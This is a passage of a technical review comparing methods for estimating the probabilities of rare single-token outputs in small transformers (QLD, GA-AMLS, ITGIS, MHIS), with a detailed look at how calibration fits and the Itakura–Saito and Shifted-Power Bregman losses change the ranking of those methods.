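The exponents follow from how far the samples reach. The largest of n standard Gaussian draws is about √(2 ln n). If the target depends on a weighted sum ra + sb, with r and s positive, the best synthetic sample reaches about (r + s)√(2 ln n), while the standard deviation of the sum is √(r² + s²). The probability that a Gaussian exceeds z standard deviations is roughly exp(−z²/2). Setting this equal to p for the best synthetic sample and solving for n gives

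n ≈ p^(−(r² + s²)/(r + s)²).

Equal weights give an exponent of −1/2, weights of 1 and 2 give −5/9, and a zero weight gives −1. By this measure, a moderately uneven split therefore loses little of the gain, and only a very lopsided one loses most of it.

The formula gives the number of samples at which hits start to appear, but with an uneven split, an accurate estimate takes more. With 100,000 samples in the third scenario, a single hit among the 10^10 pairs gives an estimate of 10^-10, ten times too low for p = 10^-9. In most real occurrences of the event, b is larger than any value in a sample of that size. Seeing values of b that large takes about p^(-4/5) samples, or 16 million. With equal weights, an accurate estimate takes no more samples than the formula gives.

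QLD's choice of d does not guarantee an even split. The acceptance region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so every activation in it extends at least ℓ along d. If none of the sampled activations extends that far, no pair can succeed and QLD returns zero. If only one rival mattered, the acceptance region would be everything on one side of a flat boundary. The shortest vector would then be perpendicular to the boundary and b would make no difference, as in the first row of the table, so QLD would do no better than naive sampling.

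The gain over naive sampling has to come from the other rivals, since a large a produces the target only if b keeps them all below it. If p = 10^-9 is split evenly between a and b, about two of the 65,536 samples should reach ℓ along d, and about one b in 32,000 should then keep all the rivals below the target. How close a given token comes to an even split depends on the unembedding matrix and on how the activations vary. Wu and Hilton chose the shortest vector by experiment. Their other candidates included the target's own column of the unembedding matrix, translated into whitened space, and the average of a Gaussian restricted to the acceptance region.

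Wu and Hilton also ran QLD with far more samples to test whether the limited budget was limiting QLD's accuracy. It improved, but levelled off before matching the importance sampling methods. They attribute this to the independence assumption. The plateau is consistent with that explanation, because extra samples would eventually compensate for an uneven split but would not remove the bias from a false independence assumption. The tolerance error in the public code may have contributed by giving poor directions for some tokens, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Parulekar and Liu still found overestimation after correcting it.

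### Reaching the rare region in stages

Parulekar and Liu designed an estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), to avoid recombination. It fits an explicit distribution to the activations, then works towards the acceptance region through a series of easier events. Earlier researchers had used such staged sampling on the inputs of image classifiers, where a small random change to an image gives another image. Activations, unlike text, can also be changed by small amounts.

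The method gives each activation u a score s(u), the target's logit minus the highest rival logit. The target wins when the score passes zero. For a rising series of thresholds L_1 < L_2 < … < L_K = 0, the probability of winning is a product:

Pr[s ≥ 0] = Pr[s ≥ L_1] · Pr[s ≥ L_2 | s ≥ L_1] · … · Pr[s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)].

Each factor can be large enough to measure with a modest sample, even if the product is tiny. GA-AMLS keeps a population of 2,000 activations, called particles, which it first draws from the whitened activations of real inputs. It then repeats four steps:

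1. Compute the score of every particle.
2. Set the next threshold at the 60th percentile of the scores, or at zero if that is lower, and multiply the running estimate by the fraction of particles at or above it.
3. Discard the particles below the threshold and copy survivors at random until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move every particle through 900 random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold.

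Each full stage multiplies the estimate by about 0.4, so a probability of 10^-9 takes about 23 stages. No stage requires observing an event with less than a 40% chance.

The moves in the last step keep the population from collapsing into copies of a few lucky particles. They use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a relative of the random walk in MHIS for continuous spaces. From a particle at u, MALA proposes

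u′ = u + h∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ,

where π is the density of the fitted distribution, h is a step size and ξ is standard Gaussian noise. The gradient term pulls particles towards typical activations, and the rising thresholds push them towards the target. A move that stays above the threshold still has to pass a Metropolis–Hastings test, which keeps the particles distributed according to π within the permitted region. The gradient here is that of the fitted density, so GA-AMLS needs no backward pass through the model.

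All this sampling makes the method slow. In Parulekar and Liu's measurements, it took 300 to 400 times as long per target token as QLD, and about three to seven times as long as the importance sampling methods.

### How thick the tails should be

In its ideal form, multilevel splitting gives an unbiased estimate of the target's probability under π. How close that probability is to p depends on how well π matches the real activations in the region that produces the target. The same difficulty makes GLD fail.

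For π, Parulekar and Liu use a separate Student-t distribution for each of the 512 whitened coordinates. A Student-t distribution is bell-shaped like a Gaussian but has heavier tails. As its degrees-of-freedom parameter grows, the tails get lighter and the distribution approaches a Gaussian. With the default of 5 degrees of freedom, a coordinate exceeds 6 with probability of about 9 × 10^-4, compared with 10^-9 under a standard Gaussian. Parulekar and Liu chose this distribution by tuning on tokens with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3, which naive sampling can measure. In those runs, the error with a Gaussian was typically about five times as large as with the matching Student-t.

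They then tested how much the tails matter for the rare tokens themselves. For each of three input distributions (hex, colon and english), they took 12 target tokens from the two-layer model, ran GA-AMLS once per token, and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. The hex distribution, the hardest of the three, gave these results:

| Fitted distribution, hex | Share of estimates at least 1,000 times too low | Tokens out of 12 |
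|---|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | about 0% | 0 |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom (default) | 8% | 1 |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% | 6 |
| Gaussian | 92% | 11 |

Tail thickness had much less effect on the colon and english distributions. With so few tokens, the difference between 3 and 5 degrees of freedom depends on one estimate, but the difference between the default and the Gaussian is too large to attribute to chance. The test may not completely isolate the effect of the tails. In the published algorithm, each Student-t has a scale of 1, which gives a variance of 5/3 at 5 degrees of freedom, while whitened coordinates have a variance of 1. If the other settings used the same scale, lowering the degrees of freedom also widened the whole distribution.

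GA-AMLS also makes an independence assumption, since π treats all 512 coordinates as independent. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this, but argue that an explicit fitted distribution at least lets researchers inspect the assumption and replace it. They tried one replacement, a joint Student-t distribution with the same 5 degrees of freedom but a tail shared by all the coordinates. One can sample from it by multiplying a vector of independent Gaussian values by a single random factor. When that factor is large, all the coordinates tend to be large in magnitude.

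On the hex distribution, the shared tail reduced the share of severe underestimates from 8% to 0%. This is a difference of one token, so it is weak evidence that the shared tail fits better in general. The result is consistent with some inputs making activations large in many directions at once, which could also explain QLD's overestimates.

A random walk that explores too slowly could also cause severe underestimates, but the diagnostics are evidence against that explanation. MALA accepted close to its intended 57% of moves, even in runs whose final estimates were far too low. In the runs that Parulekar and Liu examined, a particle's score stopped depending on its earlier values within tens of steps, and each stage had 900 steps. When they repeated the estimates five times for each of 264 tokens, variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in log error in any setting.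 The large errors therefore recur for the same tokens, as they would if the fitted distribution were wrong.

### Activations that no input produces

Even if the fitted distribution matched the tails well, it would be continuous, while the real activations form a finite set, with at most one for each possible input. Parulekar and Liu warn that the extreme activations GA-AMLS reaches may not correspond to any sequence of tokens. Fitting π to the activations of real inputs keeps the particles near plausible values, but they may still be activations that no input produces. If no input in D produces the target, p is exactly 0, but GA-AMLS can still return a positive estimate.

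QLD has the same problem. The models normalise the final activation just before unembedding, and QLD recombines activations after that step. A synthetic activation made from two inputs will usually violate the normalisation, so no input could produce it. GA-AMLS recombines activations from before the normalisation and normalises them when computing scores. This removes the mismatch but doesn't show that any input would produce the synthetic activation.

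When extrapolation finds an activation that would produce the target, it does not supply an input that leads to that activation. Confirming that the model can produce the target therefore requires searching for such an input, whereas importance sampling already supplies one that anyone can run through the model.

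## What the 2024 experiments found

Both importance sampling methods beat both activation extrapolation methods on average at every model size, and all four beat a constant guess. To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton needed an error measure that gives the same relative error equal weight at probabilities of 10^-5 and 10^-9. Ordinary squared error doesn't do this. An estimate of 10^-6 for a token with probability 10^-9 is a thousand times too high, and its squared error is about 10^-12. An estimate of 8 × 10^-6 for a token with probability 10^-5 is off by 20%, but its squared error is four times as large.

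### The Itakura–Saito loss

Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which Fumitada Itakura and Shuzo Saito devised in the 1960s to compare the spectrum of a signal with an approximation of it. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the loss is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

It is zero when the estimate is exactly right and positive otherwise. For a tenfold overestimate, p/p̂ is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40. For a tenfold underestimate, p/p̂ is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70. The difference widens quickly as errors grow:

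| Size of error | Loss if the estimate is too high | Loss if the estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 10-fold | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 100-fold | 3.62 | 94.4 |
| 1,000-fold | 5.91 | 992 |

Large overestimates cost roughly the logarithm of the error, and large underestimates cost roughly the error itself. (A footnote in the Alignment Research Center's post swaps the estimate and the truth in the formula, which would reverse this asymmetry.)

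The loss is also a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting an honest best guess minimises the expected loss. For someone who is unsure of p, that guess is the mean of the possible values, weighted by how likely each one is. If p is equally likely to be 10^-6 or 10^-8, the best estimate is about 5 × 10^-7.

The same property determines how well a constant can do. The best constant for a set of targets is the arithmetic mean of their true probabilities, and its average loss is the logarithm of the ratio of that mean to their geometric mean. For targets spread evenly on a log scale between 10^-9 and 10^-5, the loss is 2.38. The constants in the experiments scored slightly worse, between 2.49 and 2.62, because the targets included more tokens from the rare end of the range than an even spread would. Parulekar and Liu found that 51% of the targets in the one-layer model appeared fewer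 than 200 times in the reference runs, which corresponds to p below about 4.7 × 10^-8. An even spread would put 42% of the targets below that probability.

Noise in the reference probabilities adds a little to every method's loss. Parulekar and Liu put the standard error of the reference value at about 48% for a token with p = 10^-9 and 15% for one with p = 10^-8, so even a perfect estimator would have an average loss of about 0.12 on the rarest tokens and 0.01 on tokens ten times as common. Both figures are small compared with the losses of the methods tested.

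### The calibration fit

An estimate of zero makes p/p̂ infinite, so a single zero among 256 targets would make a method's average loss infinite too. Since the importance sampling methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton transformed every raw estimate x before scoring it, replacing it with

a·x^c + b.

Each of the three constants corrects a different kind of error. If a method's estimates are always 100 times too high, setting a to 0.01 removes the error. The exponent c stretches or compresses the estimates on a log scale. Suppose a method returns 10^-5 for a token with probability 10^-5 but 10^-7 for a token with probability 10^-9. Its estimates span only two of the four orders of magnitude between the true probabilities. Setting c = 2 and a = 10^5 makes both estimates exact.

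Adding the constant b to every estimate replaces zeros and limits the loss from positive estimates that are far too low. A single thousandfold underestimate among 256 targets adds 3.9 to the average loss, which is more than the entire average loss of a constant guess. With b = 10^-8, a zero estimate for a token with p = 10^-7 becomes a tenfold underestimate, with a loss of 6.70. But b can also make good estimates worse. The same b turns a perfect estimate for a token with p = 10^-9 into an elevenfold overestimate, raising its loss from 0 to 1.49.

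Wu and Hilton chose the three constants that minimised the Itakura–Saito loss, fitting them separately for each combination of method, model and input distribution. They used leave-one-out cross-validation to keep a token's own probability from influencing its score. In a setting with 256 targets, they fitted the constants to 255, computed the loss on the remaining one, repeated this for every target and averaged the losses. Fitting only three constants to 255 data points leaves little room for overfitting. But the fit requires the true probabilities of those 255 targets, which would not be available for outputs too rare to measure. Parulekar and Liu later rescored the methods without the fit.

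The fit removes any error shared by all tokens in a setting, so the calibrated loss mainly measures how well a method distinguishes rarer targets from more common ones. If a method returned zero for every target, as naive sampling mostly does, the fit would replace every estimate with b, and the method would score the same as the best constant estimate.

### Average losses

The table gives the calibrated Itakura–Saito loss for each model, averaged over the eight input distributions. Lower is better.

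| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

GLD's loss is only about 5% lower than the constant baseline's, even though its formula has four parameters fitted to the true probabilities. QLD's loss is 32% lower than the baseline's on the one-layer model and 18% lower on the four-layer model. The better of the two importance sampling methods has a loss 45% lower than the baseline's on the one-layer model, 36% lower on the two-layer model and 44% lower on the four-layer model.

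These losses are easier to interpret as relative errors. If a method's calibrated errors followed a bell curve on a log scale, a loss of L would correspond to a typical error (one standard deviation) of a factor of exp(√(2L)). At four layers, that factor would be about 5.6 for MHIS, 7.1 for ITGIS, 8.0 for QLD and 9.3 for GLD. At one layer, it would be about 5.2 for ITGIS and 6.3 for QLD. These factors are only a rough guide because the real errors may not follow a bell curve. They suggest that even the best method is usually accurate only to within about an order of magnitude, and that it is moderately more accurate than QLD.

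### Variation between input distributions

The averages combine input distributions with very different results. On the icl prompts, which spell out ARCTHEORY with a word for each letter, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 and QLD 2.39 in the four-layer model. By the same rough conversion, these losses correspond to typical errors of a factor of about 2.9 for MHIS and 8.9 for QLD.

One such result can shift an average over eight distributions. Without icl, MHIS's four-layer average would be 1.61 instead of 1.48. That difference of 0.13 is almost as large as MHIS's whole improvement from two layers to four, so the improvement may be due more to particular distributions than to depth. MHIS's lead over QLD is more robust, because without icl QLD's average would still be 2.13.

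When Hilton presented the results in 2025, an audience member asked about the wide scatter of QLD's losses within a single model size. Hilton replied that each point represented a different input distribution and that some distributions were probably much easier than others.

MHIS had the lowest loss in 12 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, ITGIS in 11, and QLD in one, the spanish distribution with the one-layer model. GLD never had the lowest loss. This count is slightly biased towards importance sampling, which had two strong candidates in each setting while activation extrapolation had only QLD. But both importance sampling methods also have a lower average loss than QLD at every depth. The smallest gap is 0.15, between MHIS and QLD at one layer.

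### Why the best method changes with depth

ITGIS has the lowest average loss on the one-layer model, MHIS has the lowest on the four-layer model, and the two are nearly tied on the two-layer model. The ranking changes mostly because ITGIS's loss rises by 0.55 from one layer to four, while MHIS's loss varies by no more than 0.17.

Wu and Hilton attribute this to interactions between tokens. They argue that larger models are harder to approximate with linear functions and more likely to respond to combinations of tokens. ITGIS scores each token separately, whereas MHIS scores the whole input.

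The icl prompts illustrate how this could matter. Suppose a model has learned to find the earlier occurrence of the final letter and copy the word that came with it. It then outputs "crack" when the prompt contains "C for crack" and ends in "C for". If the prompt ends in any other letter, changing the word after the earlier C has little effect on the logit for "crack", so the gradient barely favors putting "crack" there. Only about one prompt in 26 ends in C, and averaging over ordinary prompts dilutes the signal accordingly. MHIS can change the final letter to C in one step and then use the gradient of the new prompt to choose the word. ITGIS could also find the combination, but only once its proposal had made a final C common. A deeper model has more attention blocks that can do this matching and copying. The losses alone can't show whether this mechanism explains MHIS's low loss on icl.

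The explanation fits the design of the two methods, but the evidence for it is indirect. The experiments used only one model at each depth, so any other difference between the three models could have contributed. QLD's loss also rises by 0.46 between one layer and four, although QLD never scores input tokens, so deeper models may be harder for reasons unrelated to ITGIS's linear approximation. A small part of the increase comes from the choice of targets, because the constant's loss depends only on the true probabilities and it rises by 0.13.

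The rejection rate in MHIS offers a more direct test of whether interactions matter more in deeper models. The random walk rejects a candidate replacement only when the gradient mispredicts its effect. If interactions do matter more in deeper models, the walk should reject more candidates as depth increases, given a fixed temperature and the same input distribution.

### Squared error on a log scale

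Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by squared error in log space,

(ln p − ln p̂)².

Under this measure, a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of 5.30. It is not a proper scoring rule, because someone unsure of p does best by reporting the geometric mean of the possible values rather than the arithmetic mean. If p is equally likely to be 10^-6 or 10^-8, the best report is 10^-7, about a fifth of the arithmetic mean. The measure is also undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton again applied a calibration fit, this time choosing its constants to minimise the log-space error.

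The overall order of the methods was the same under both losses, so the ranking doesn't depend on the Itakura–Saito loss's much heavier penalty for underestimates. Both sets of scores were computed after a calibration fit, so they don't show how the methods would compare without one.

### What the ranking covers

The experiments ranked four simple methods, after calibration, on three small transformers and eight input distributions with independent tokens. Better importance sampling or activation extrapolation methods could change the ranking.

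The researchers had no obvious reason to favour importance sampling, which performed best. The Alignment Research Center was mainly interested in activation extrapolation, as an early example of estimation methods that use a network's internal computations instead of searching for triggers. Hilton said the team still put a lot of effort into making importance sampling work well, since it could be useful even if it failed in the worst cases. The Center's post also says that more advanced samplers, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have beaten both ITGIS and MHIS. A stronger sampler would have widened importance sampling's lead over activation extrapolation. However, the published QLD losses predate Parulekar and Liu's correction to the code, so they probably make QLD look somewhat worse than it is.

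Wu reports that the team also tried estimators based on covariance propagation during the exploratory phase. These start from the mean and covariance of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes them, treating the activations as Gaussian throughout, whereas QLD models only the final activation. The covariance propagation estimators performed poorly, which Wu attributes to activations that were far from Gaussian, and the team left them out of the final comparison.

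## How the choice of scoring changes the ranking

Bernard, Cohen and colleagues point out that naive sampling, though unbiased, can still be useless because it almost always returns 0 when the event is rare.

Common measures of error can rank the same estimates differently. Liu and colleagues report percentage errors. For an event with a reference probability of 2.19 × 10^-5, one version of their sampler gave 1.25 × 10^-6 and another gave 4.40 × 10^-5. The low estimate is off by 94% and the high one by 101%, so the low one ranks slightly better. As ratios, though, the low estimate is off by a factor of 17.5 and the high one by a factor of 2. Under percentage error, even an estimate of 0 ranks above the high one, because it is off by 100%. Angell and colleagues average the logarithm of the ratio between an estimate and a brute-force value. This gives equal weight to overestimates and underestimates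 by the same factor, but it is undefined when the estimate is 0.

Wu and Hilton also had to handle zeros in the 2024 comparison, and they used the calibration fit to do so. When Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates without the fit, activation extrapolation scored better than importance sampling.

### The objection to the calibration fit

Parulekar and Liu object that the constants in the fit, a·x^c + b, depend on true probabilities that nobody would have in practice. Their own scoring also compares estimates with true values, as any evaluation must, but they distinguish this from using the true values to adjust the estimates before scoring them.

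The fit also helps importance sampling more than QLD, because importance sampling's average loss would be infinite without it. Importance sampling returns 0 mainly for the rarest tokens, so the fit can set b close to their typical probability, which turns each zero into a reasonable guess. QLD tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens, and the constants a and c can correct much of that.

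A developer could avoid the objection by fitting the constants on common tokens, whose frequencies naive sampling can measure, and applying them to rare ones. The constant b would probably transfer badly, because zeros are less frequent among common tokens and the right replacement for a zero depends on how rare the unmeasured tokens are. Neither team tested this.

### A loss that stays finite at zero

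Parulekar and Liu's replacement is the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

B(p, p̂) = ∫ (t − p) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The integral adds up a penalty as t moves from the true probability p to the estimate. The factor t − p makes the penalty grow with distance from p, and the factor (t + ε)^(−α) makes it larger near zero. The small constant ε keeps the second factor finite when t reaches 0. Parulekar and Liu multiply each target's loss by p^(α−2), so that a tenfold error gives about the same loss at 10^-9 as at 10^-5. With ε = 0, setting α to 0 gives half the ordinary squared error, and setting it to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

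The parameter α controls how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With ε = 0, the weighted cost of an m-fold error is

- ∫ (u − 1) · u^(−α) du for an overestimate, and
- ∫ (u − 1) · u^(α−3) du for an underestimate,

where u runs from 1 to m in both cases. The two exponents are equal when α = 1.5, so at that value errors in either direction cost the same. Underestimates cost more when α is higher. At α = 1.5 both integrals come to 2√m + 2/√m − 4, which is 2.96 for a tenfold error, 16.2 for a hundredfold error and 59.3 for a thousandfold error.

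A zero costs roughly what an estimate of ε would cost if the loss had no shift. Parulekar and Liu set ε to 3.5 × 10^-12 for α = 1.5 and to 3.3 × 10^-13 for α = 2, which gives these penalties:

| True probability p | Cost of a zero, α = 1.5 | Cost of a zero, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 | 30 | 3,000 |
| 10^-8 | 103 | 30,000 |
| 10^-7 | 334 | 300,000 |
| 10^-6 | 1,065 | 3 million |
| 10^-5 | 3,377 | 30 million |

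Estimates of zero add the most to the loss for the more common tokens, because the gap between p and ε is widest there. A few zero estimates for tokens with probabilities near 10^-5 can therefore dominate an average over 256 targets.

Parulekar and Liu describe the SPB loss as a proper scoring rule. The unweighted loss is proper, but the weight p^(α−2) changes the best report for someone who is unsure of p. Suppose again that p is equally likely to be 10^-6 or 10^-8. At α = 1.5, the weight makes the rarer case count ten times as much, and the report with the lowest expected loss is 10^-7, as it is for log-space squared error. At α = 2, the weight is 1 for every target, so the loss is proper.

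### The reversed ranking

Parulekar and Liu compared four methods on the 2024 benchmark: MHIS, ITGIS, QLD, and their own GA-AMLS, which moves a population of activations towards the target region in stages. The table shows the average loss over the eight input distributions.

| Method | 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 1 layer, α = 2 | 2 layers, α = 2 | 4 layers, α = 2 |
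|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

At α = 1.5, QLD has a lower loss than both importance sampling methods in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, compared with only one in 2024. GA-AMLS has the lowest loss of all the methods in 19 combinations. The ranking of the two importance sampling methods hardly changes. ITGIS is still better on the one-layer model, MHIS is still better on the four-layer model, and the two are close on the two-layer model.

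Both exceptions involve the icl prompts, which spell out ARCTHEORY. On the two-layer model, ITGIS has the lowest loss at 26, ahead of GA-AMLS at 29 and QLD at 38. On the one-layer model, ITGIS beats QLD but not GA-AMLS. But on the four-layer model, its loss on the same prompts is 940. MHIS has a loss of 39 there, its lowest in any setting.

GA-AMLS and QLD nearly tie on the two-layer model because of the hex distribution, where GA-AMLS has a loss of 273 and QLD has a loss of 66. Over the other seven distributions, the average loss is 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD.

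At α = 2, QLD has the lowest loss in all 24 combinations because it mostly overestimates, which this loss penalizes less than underestimating. On the colon inputs with the one-layer model, its loss is 5.32. If nearly all of its errors there are overestimates, as Parulekar and Liu's plots suggest, its estimates are typically around 500 times too high. GA-AMLS's estimates centre closer to the truth but vary more. In repeated runs on ten settings, the standard deviation of its error across tokens was between 0.7 and 3.1 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD. Some of its estimates therefore fall far below the truth, and these account for most of its average loss at α = 2.

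The ranking of GA-AMLS and QLD also differs between the two older losses when they are applied without a fit. GA-AMLS does better at every model size on log-space squared error, and QLD does better on the Itakura–Saito loss. The SPB loss therefore does not cause this disagreement.

QLD's lead at α = 2 is weak evidence that its estimates are good. Estimating 1 for every target, as if each rare output were certain, would give an average loss of about 15. That is lower than every average in the right half of the table except QLD's 7.9 on the one-layer model. Higher values of α make the problem worse. Parulekar and Liu suggest values between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risk, but at α = 3 the loss from an overestimate is never more than 0.5, while the loss from a tenfold underestimate is 40.5.

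QLD's average losses at α = 2 also show that it severely underestimates some probabilities. Its loss on hex inputs with the two-layer model is about 14,600. No estimate can exceed 1, so the loss from an overestimate is at most about 20, and an average this high must come from estimates that are far too low. One or two estimates of zero would be enough. QLD seems to avoid zero estimates only most of the time, although Parulekar and Liu describe it as avoiding them.

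### How much depends on the price of a zero

The losses of the importance sampling methods depend heavily on ε. Making ε a hundred times larger reduces the loss from a zero estimate by a factor of about ten at α = 1.5 and about a hundred at α = 2. Parulekar and Liu recomputed the average losses for values of ε spanning four orders of magnitude. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models for every value, and the two-layer tie remained. At α = 2, QLD kept its lead for every ε at or above their chosen value. They don't claim this for smaller values, where any zero estimates from QLD would add more to its loss. The importance sampling losses fell steeply as ε grew, and their position relative to the other two methods changed at the largest values.

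The ranking of GA-AMLS against QLD at α = 1.5 is fairly robust to ε, but the reversal of the 2024 result is less robust. Judging by the spread of the targets' probabilities, a method that returned 0 for every target would average roughly 600 to 700 at α = 1.5, which is about as bad as ITGIS's average of 707 on the four-layer model.

A user could also avoid zeros without knowing the true probabilities, by choosing the smallest probability worth worrying about, say 10^-9, and reporting that instead of 0. At α = 1.5, the loss for a zero on a token with p = 10^-5 would then be 196 instead of 3,377. Even the method that always returned 0 would have an average loss between 30 and 40, lower than QLD's at every model size. This floor coincides with the lower edge of the benchmark, which makes it look better than it might elsewhere. Still, these results suggest that much of importance sampling's loss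 comes from reporting zeros literally. Parulekar and Liu did not test a floor, and the averages do not show whether importance sampling would regain the lead with one, because large overestimates may also contribute to its losses.

A constant guess does better still. Every target lies between 10^-9 and 10^-5, so a guess of 10^-7 is never wrong by more than a factor of 100, and its loss at α = 1.5 never exceeds 16.2. Its average loss is about 4.6, well below GA-AMLS's 17 on the one-layer model. At α = 2, the constants from the 2024 study, with losses of about 2.5 to 2.6, also beat every method's average. None of the four methods' raw estimates does as well as a guess based on the range alone, though the comparison favours the constant, because someone faced with a new output would not know that its probability lay in this range.

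### Tuning, the code error and noise in the reference

The new comparison was uneven because the methods had been tuned under different scoring rules. Parulekar and Liu ran ITGIS and MHIS at the temperatures that Wu and Hilton had tuned under the old scoring. The calibration fit kept the penalty for zero estimates small, so that tuning gave little weight to avoiding them. A different temperature might produce hits for more tokens but make the estimates noisier. Parulekar and Liu chose the fitted distribution and the type of random walk for GA-AMLS by their uncalibrated losses on 100 more common tokens. Nobody has shown how much importance sampling would gain from retuning for the new loss.

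QLD did better with the corrected code. In the search for the shortest vector, each rival token sets a constraint, a quantity that must not be negative. To allow for rounding, the original code should have flagged only values below a small negative tolerance, but it flagged every value below a small positive one. At least one constraint is always exactly zero at the shortest vector, so the original code would have rejected even the correct answer. Wu and Hilton knew of tolerance errors in their code but did not expect them to affect the results.

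Parulekar and Liu do not say how much of the 2026 result is due to the correction. Rerunning the corrected QLD with the old calibration fit would settle whether the error affected the 2024 ranking, but no such rerun appears to have been published. QLD's calibrated loss would have to fall by 0.33 on the one-layer model to match ITGIS, and by 0.68 on the four-layer model to match MHIS. The second gap seems large for an error in choosing a direction, but this is only a guess.

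Noise in the reference probabilities matters much less. Even the 48% standard error at p = 10^-9 adds only about 0.1 to the loss at α = 1.5, where the smallest average loss is 17, so this noise can't explain why importance sampling fell behind.

It could matter more for the closer comparison between GA-AMLS and QLD, so Parulekar and Liu repeated that comparison without the targets that had fewer than 20 or 50 hits. GA-AMLS then no longer beat QLD at every model size. The change was clearest on the two-layer model. This seems to be mainly because the filters remove the rarest tokens, where GA-AMLS has its largest advantage. The table gives the losses at α = 1.5 for three ranges of rarity.

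| Hits in the reference runs | Approximate p | Model | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 1 × 10^-9 to 5 × 10^-9 | 1 layer | 139 | 18 |
| | | 2 layers | 108 | 18 |
| | | 4 layers | 95 | 19 |
| 50 to 199 | 1 × 10^-8 to 5 × 10^-8 | 1 layer | 73 | 16 |
| | | 2 layers | 51 | 21 |
| | | 4 layers | 45 | 12 |
| 2,000 or more | 5 × 10^-7 to 10^-5 | 1 layer | 14 | 13 |
| | | 2 layers | 15 | 89 |
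| | | 4 layers | 10 | 31 |

In the middle range, the reference values are accurate to within about 14%, and GA-AMLS still does much better than QLD. QLD's loss falls steadily as tokens become more common, and in the top range it beats GA-AMLS on two of the three models. The SPB loss can also give rarer tokens more weight by multiplying each target's loss by p^(−γ), so that at γ = 1 a token ten times rarer counts ten times as much. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS stayed ahead of QLD with γ set to 1 or 2, even after the filtering. At α = 2, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed QLD's lead but did not remove it.

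### Cost per target

GA-AMLS needs a lot of computation to achieve its lower loss at α = 1.5. Parulekar and Liu report these median times for one estimate on the two-layer model. The last column shows each time multiplied by 256, the number of targets in a full setting.

| Method | Seconds per target | Time for 256 targets |
|---|---|---|
| QLD | 1.33 | 6 minutes |
| ITGIS | 72 | 5 hours |
| MHIS | 132 | 9 hours |
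| GA-AMLS | 408 | 29 hours |

The times for QLD and GA-AMLS exclude the time spent collecting the activations, which both methods reuse for every target. After that, QLD only has to sort and search. For a probability of 10^-9, GA-AMLS's particles take about 41 million steps, and scoring each step requires computing the logits of all 48,262 tokens. Parulekar and Liu estimate that GA-AMLS needs 800 to 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations as QLD.

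GA-AMLS stays within the 2024 limit on model calls only if its scoring steps don't count toward it. Giving ITGIS and MHIS the same running time as GA-AMLS would let them draw several times as many inputs, which should make some of their zero estimates positive. Parulekar and Liu did not run that comparison. QLD would gain less from extra time, since its performance levelled off when Wu and Hilton gave it more samples in 2024.

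### Ordering tokens or giving a usable number

The two kinds of scoring can give the same estimates very different losses. Suppose an estimator is exactly right for every token with a probability above 10^-7 and returns 0 for every token below that, and the targets are spread evenly on a log scale between 10^-9 and 10^-5. With the calibration fit, its Itakura–Saito loss would be about 0.4, far better than 1.37, the lowest average of any method in 2024. The fit would leave the correct estimates almost unchanged and replace the zeros with about 2 × 10^-8. Scored on its raw estimates, the same estimator would have a loss of about 64 at α = 1.5, similar to QLD's, and about 33,000 at α = 2.

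The calibrated loss therefore measures how well a method separates rarer tokens from more common ones after someone uses the true probabilities to correct the scale of its estimates. The SPB loss measures how close the method's unadjusted estimates are to the true probabilities, and the evaluator chooses how heavily to penalize estimates of zero.

Some uses depend mainly on the relative size of the estimates. A developer deciding which of many possible failures to investigate first can tolerate estimates that are all 500 times too high. The Alignment Research Center proposes training a model to lower an estimate of its own failure probability. If every estimate were off by the same factor, the same adjustments to the model would still lower it, but an estimate of zero could not be lowered any further.

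Deciding whether to deploy a model requires an accurate estimate of the probability itself. If an output has probability 10^-9 and the model receives 2.5 billion queries a day, the output should occur two or three times a day on average. An estimate 500 times too high would predict more than a thousand cases a day, and an estimate of 0 would predict none.

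## How much each method needs to know about the network

The 2024 ranking invites a general conclusion. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the target token, whatever goes on inside the network. Activation extrapolation models part of what goes on inside, and it did worse. It is tempting to infer that nobody needs to know much about a network to estimate its rare outputs. Written out in steps, the argument is:

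1. Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation.
2. Importance sampling uses less knowledge of the network's structure.
3. The task was representative of rare outputs in general.
4. Therefore good estimates of rare outputs need little structural knowledge.

The first premise is weaker than it was, because the ranking reversed when Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates. The second looks like a plain description of the methods, but whether it is true depends on what "structural knowledge" means. The third is doubtful because the test bed had only small models, single-token outputs and triggers that a search could often find.

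### Access, assumptions and explanations

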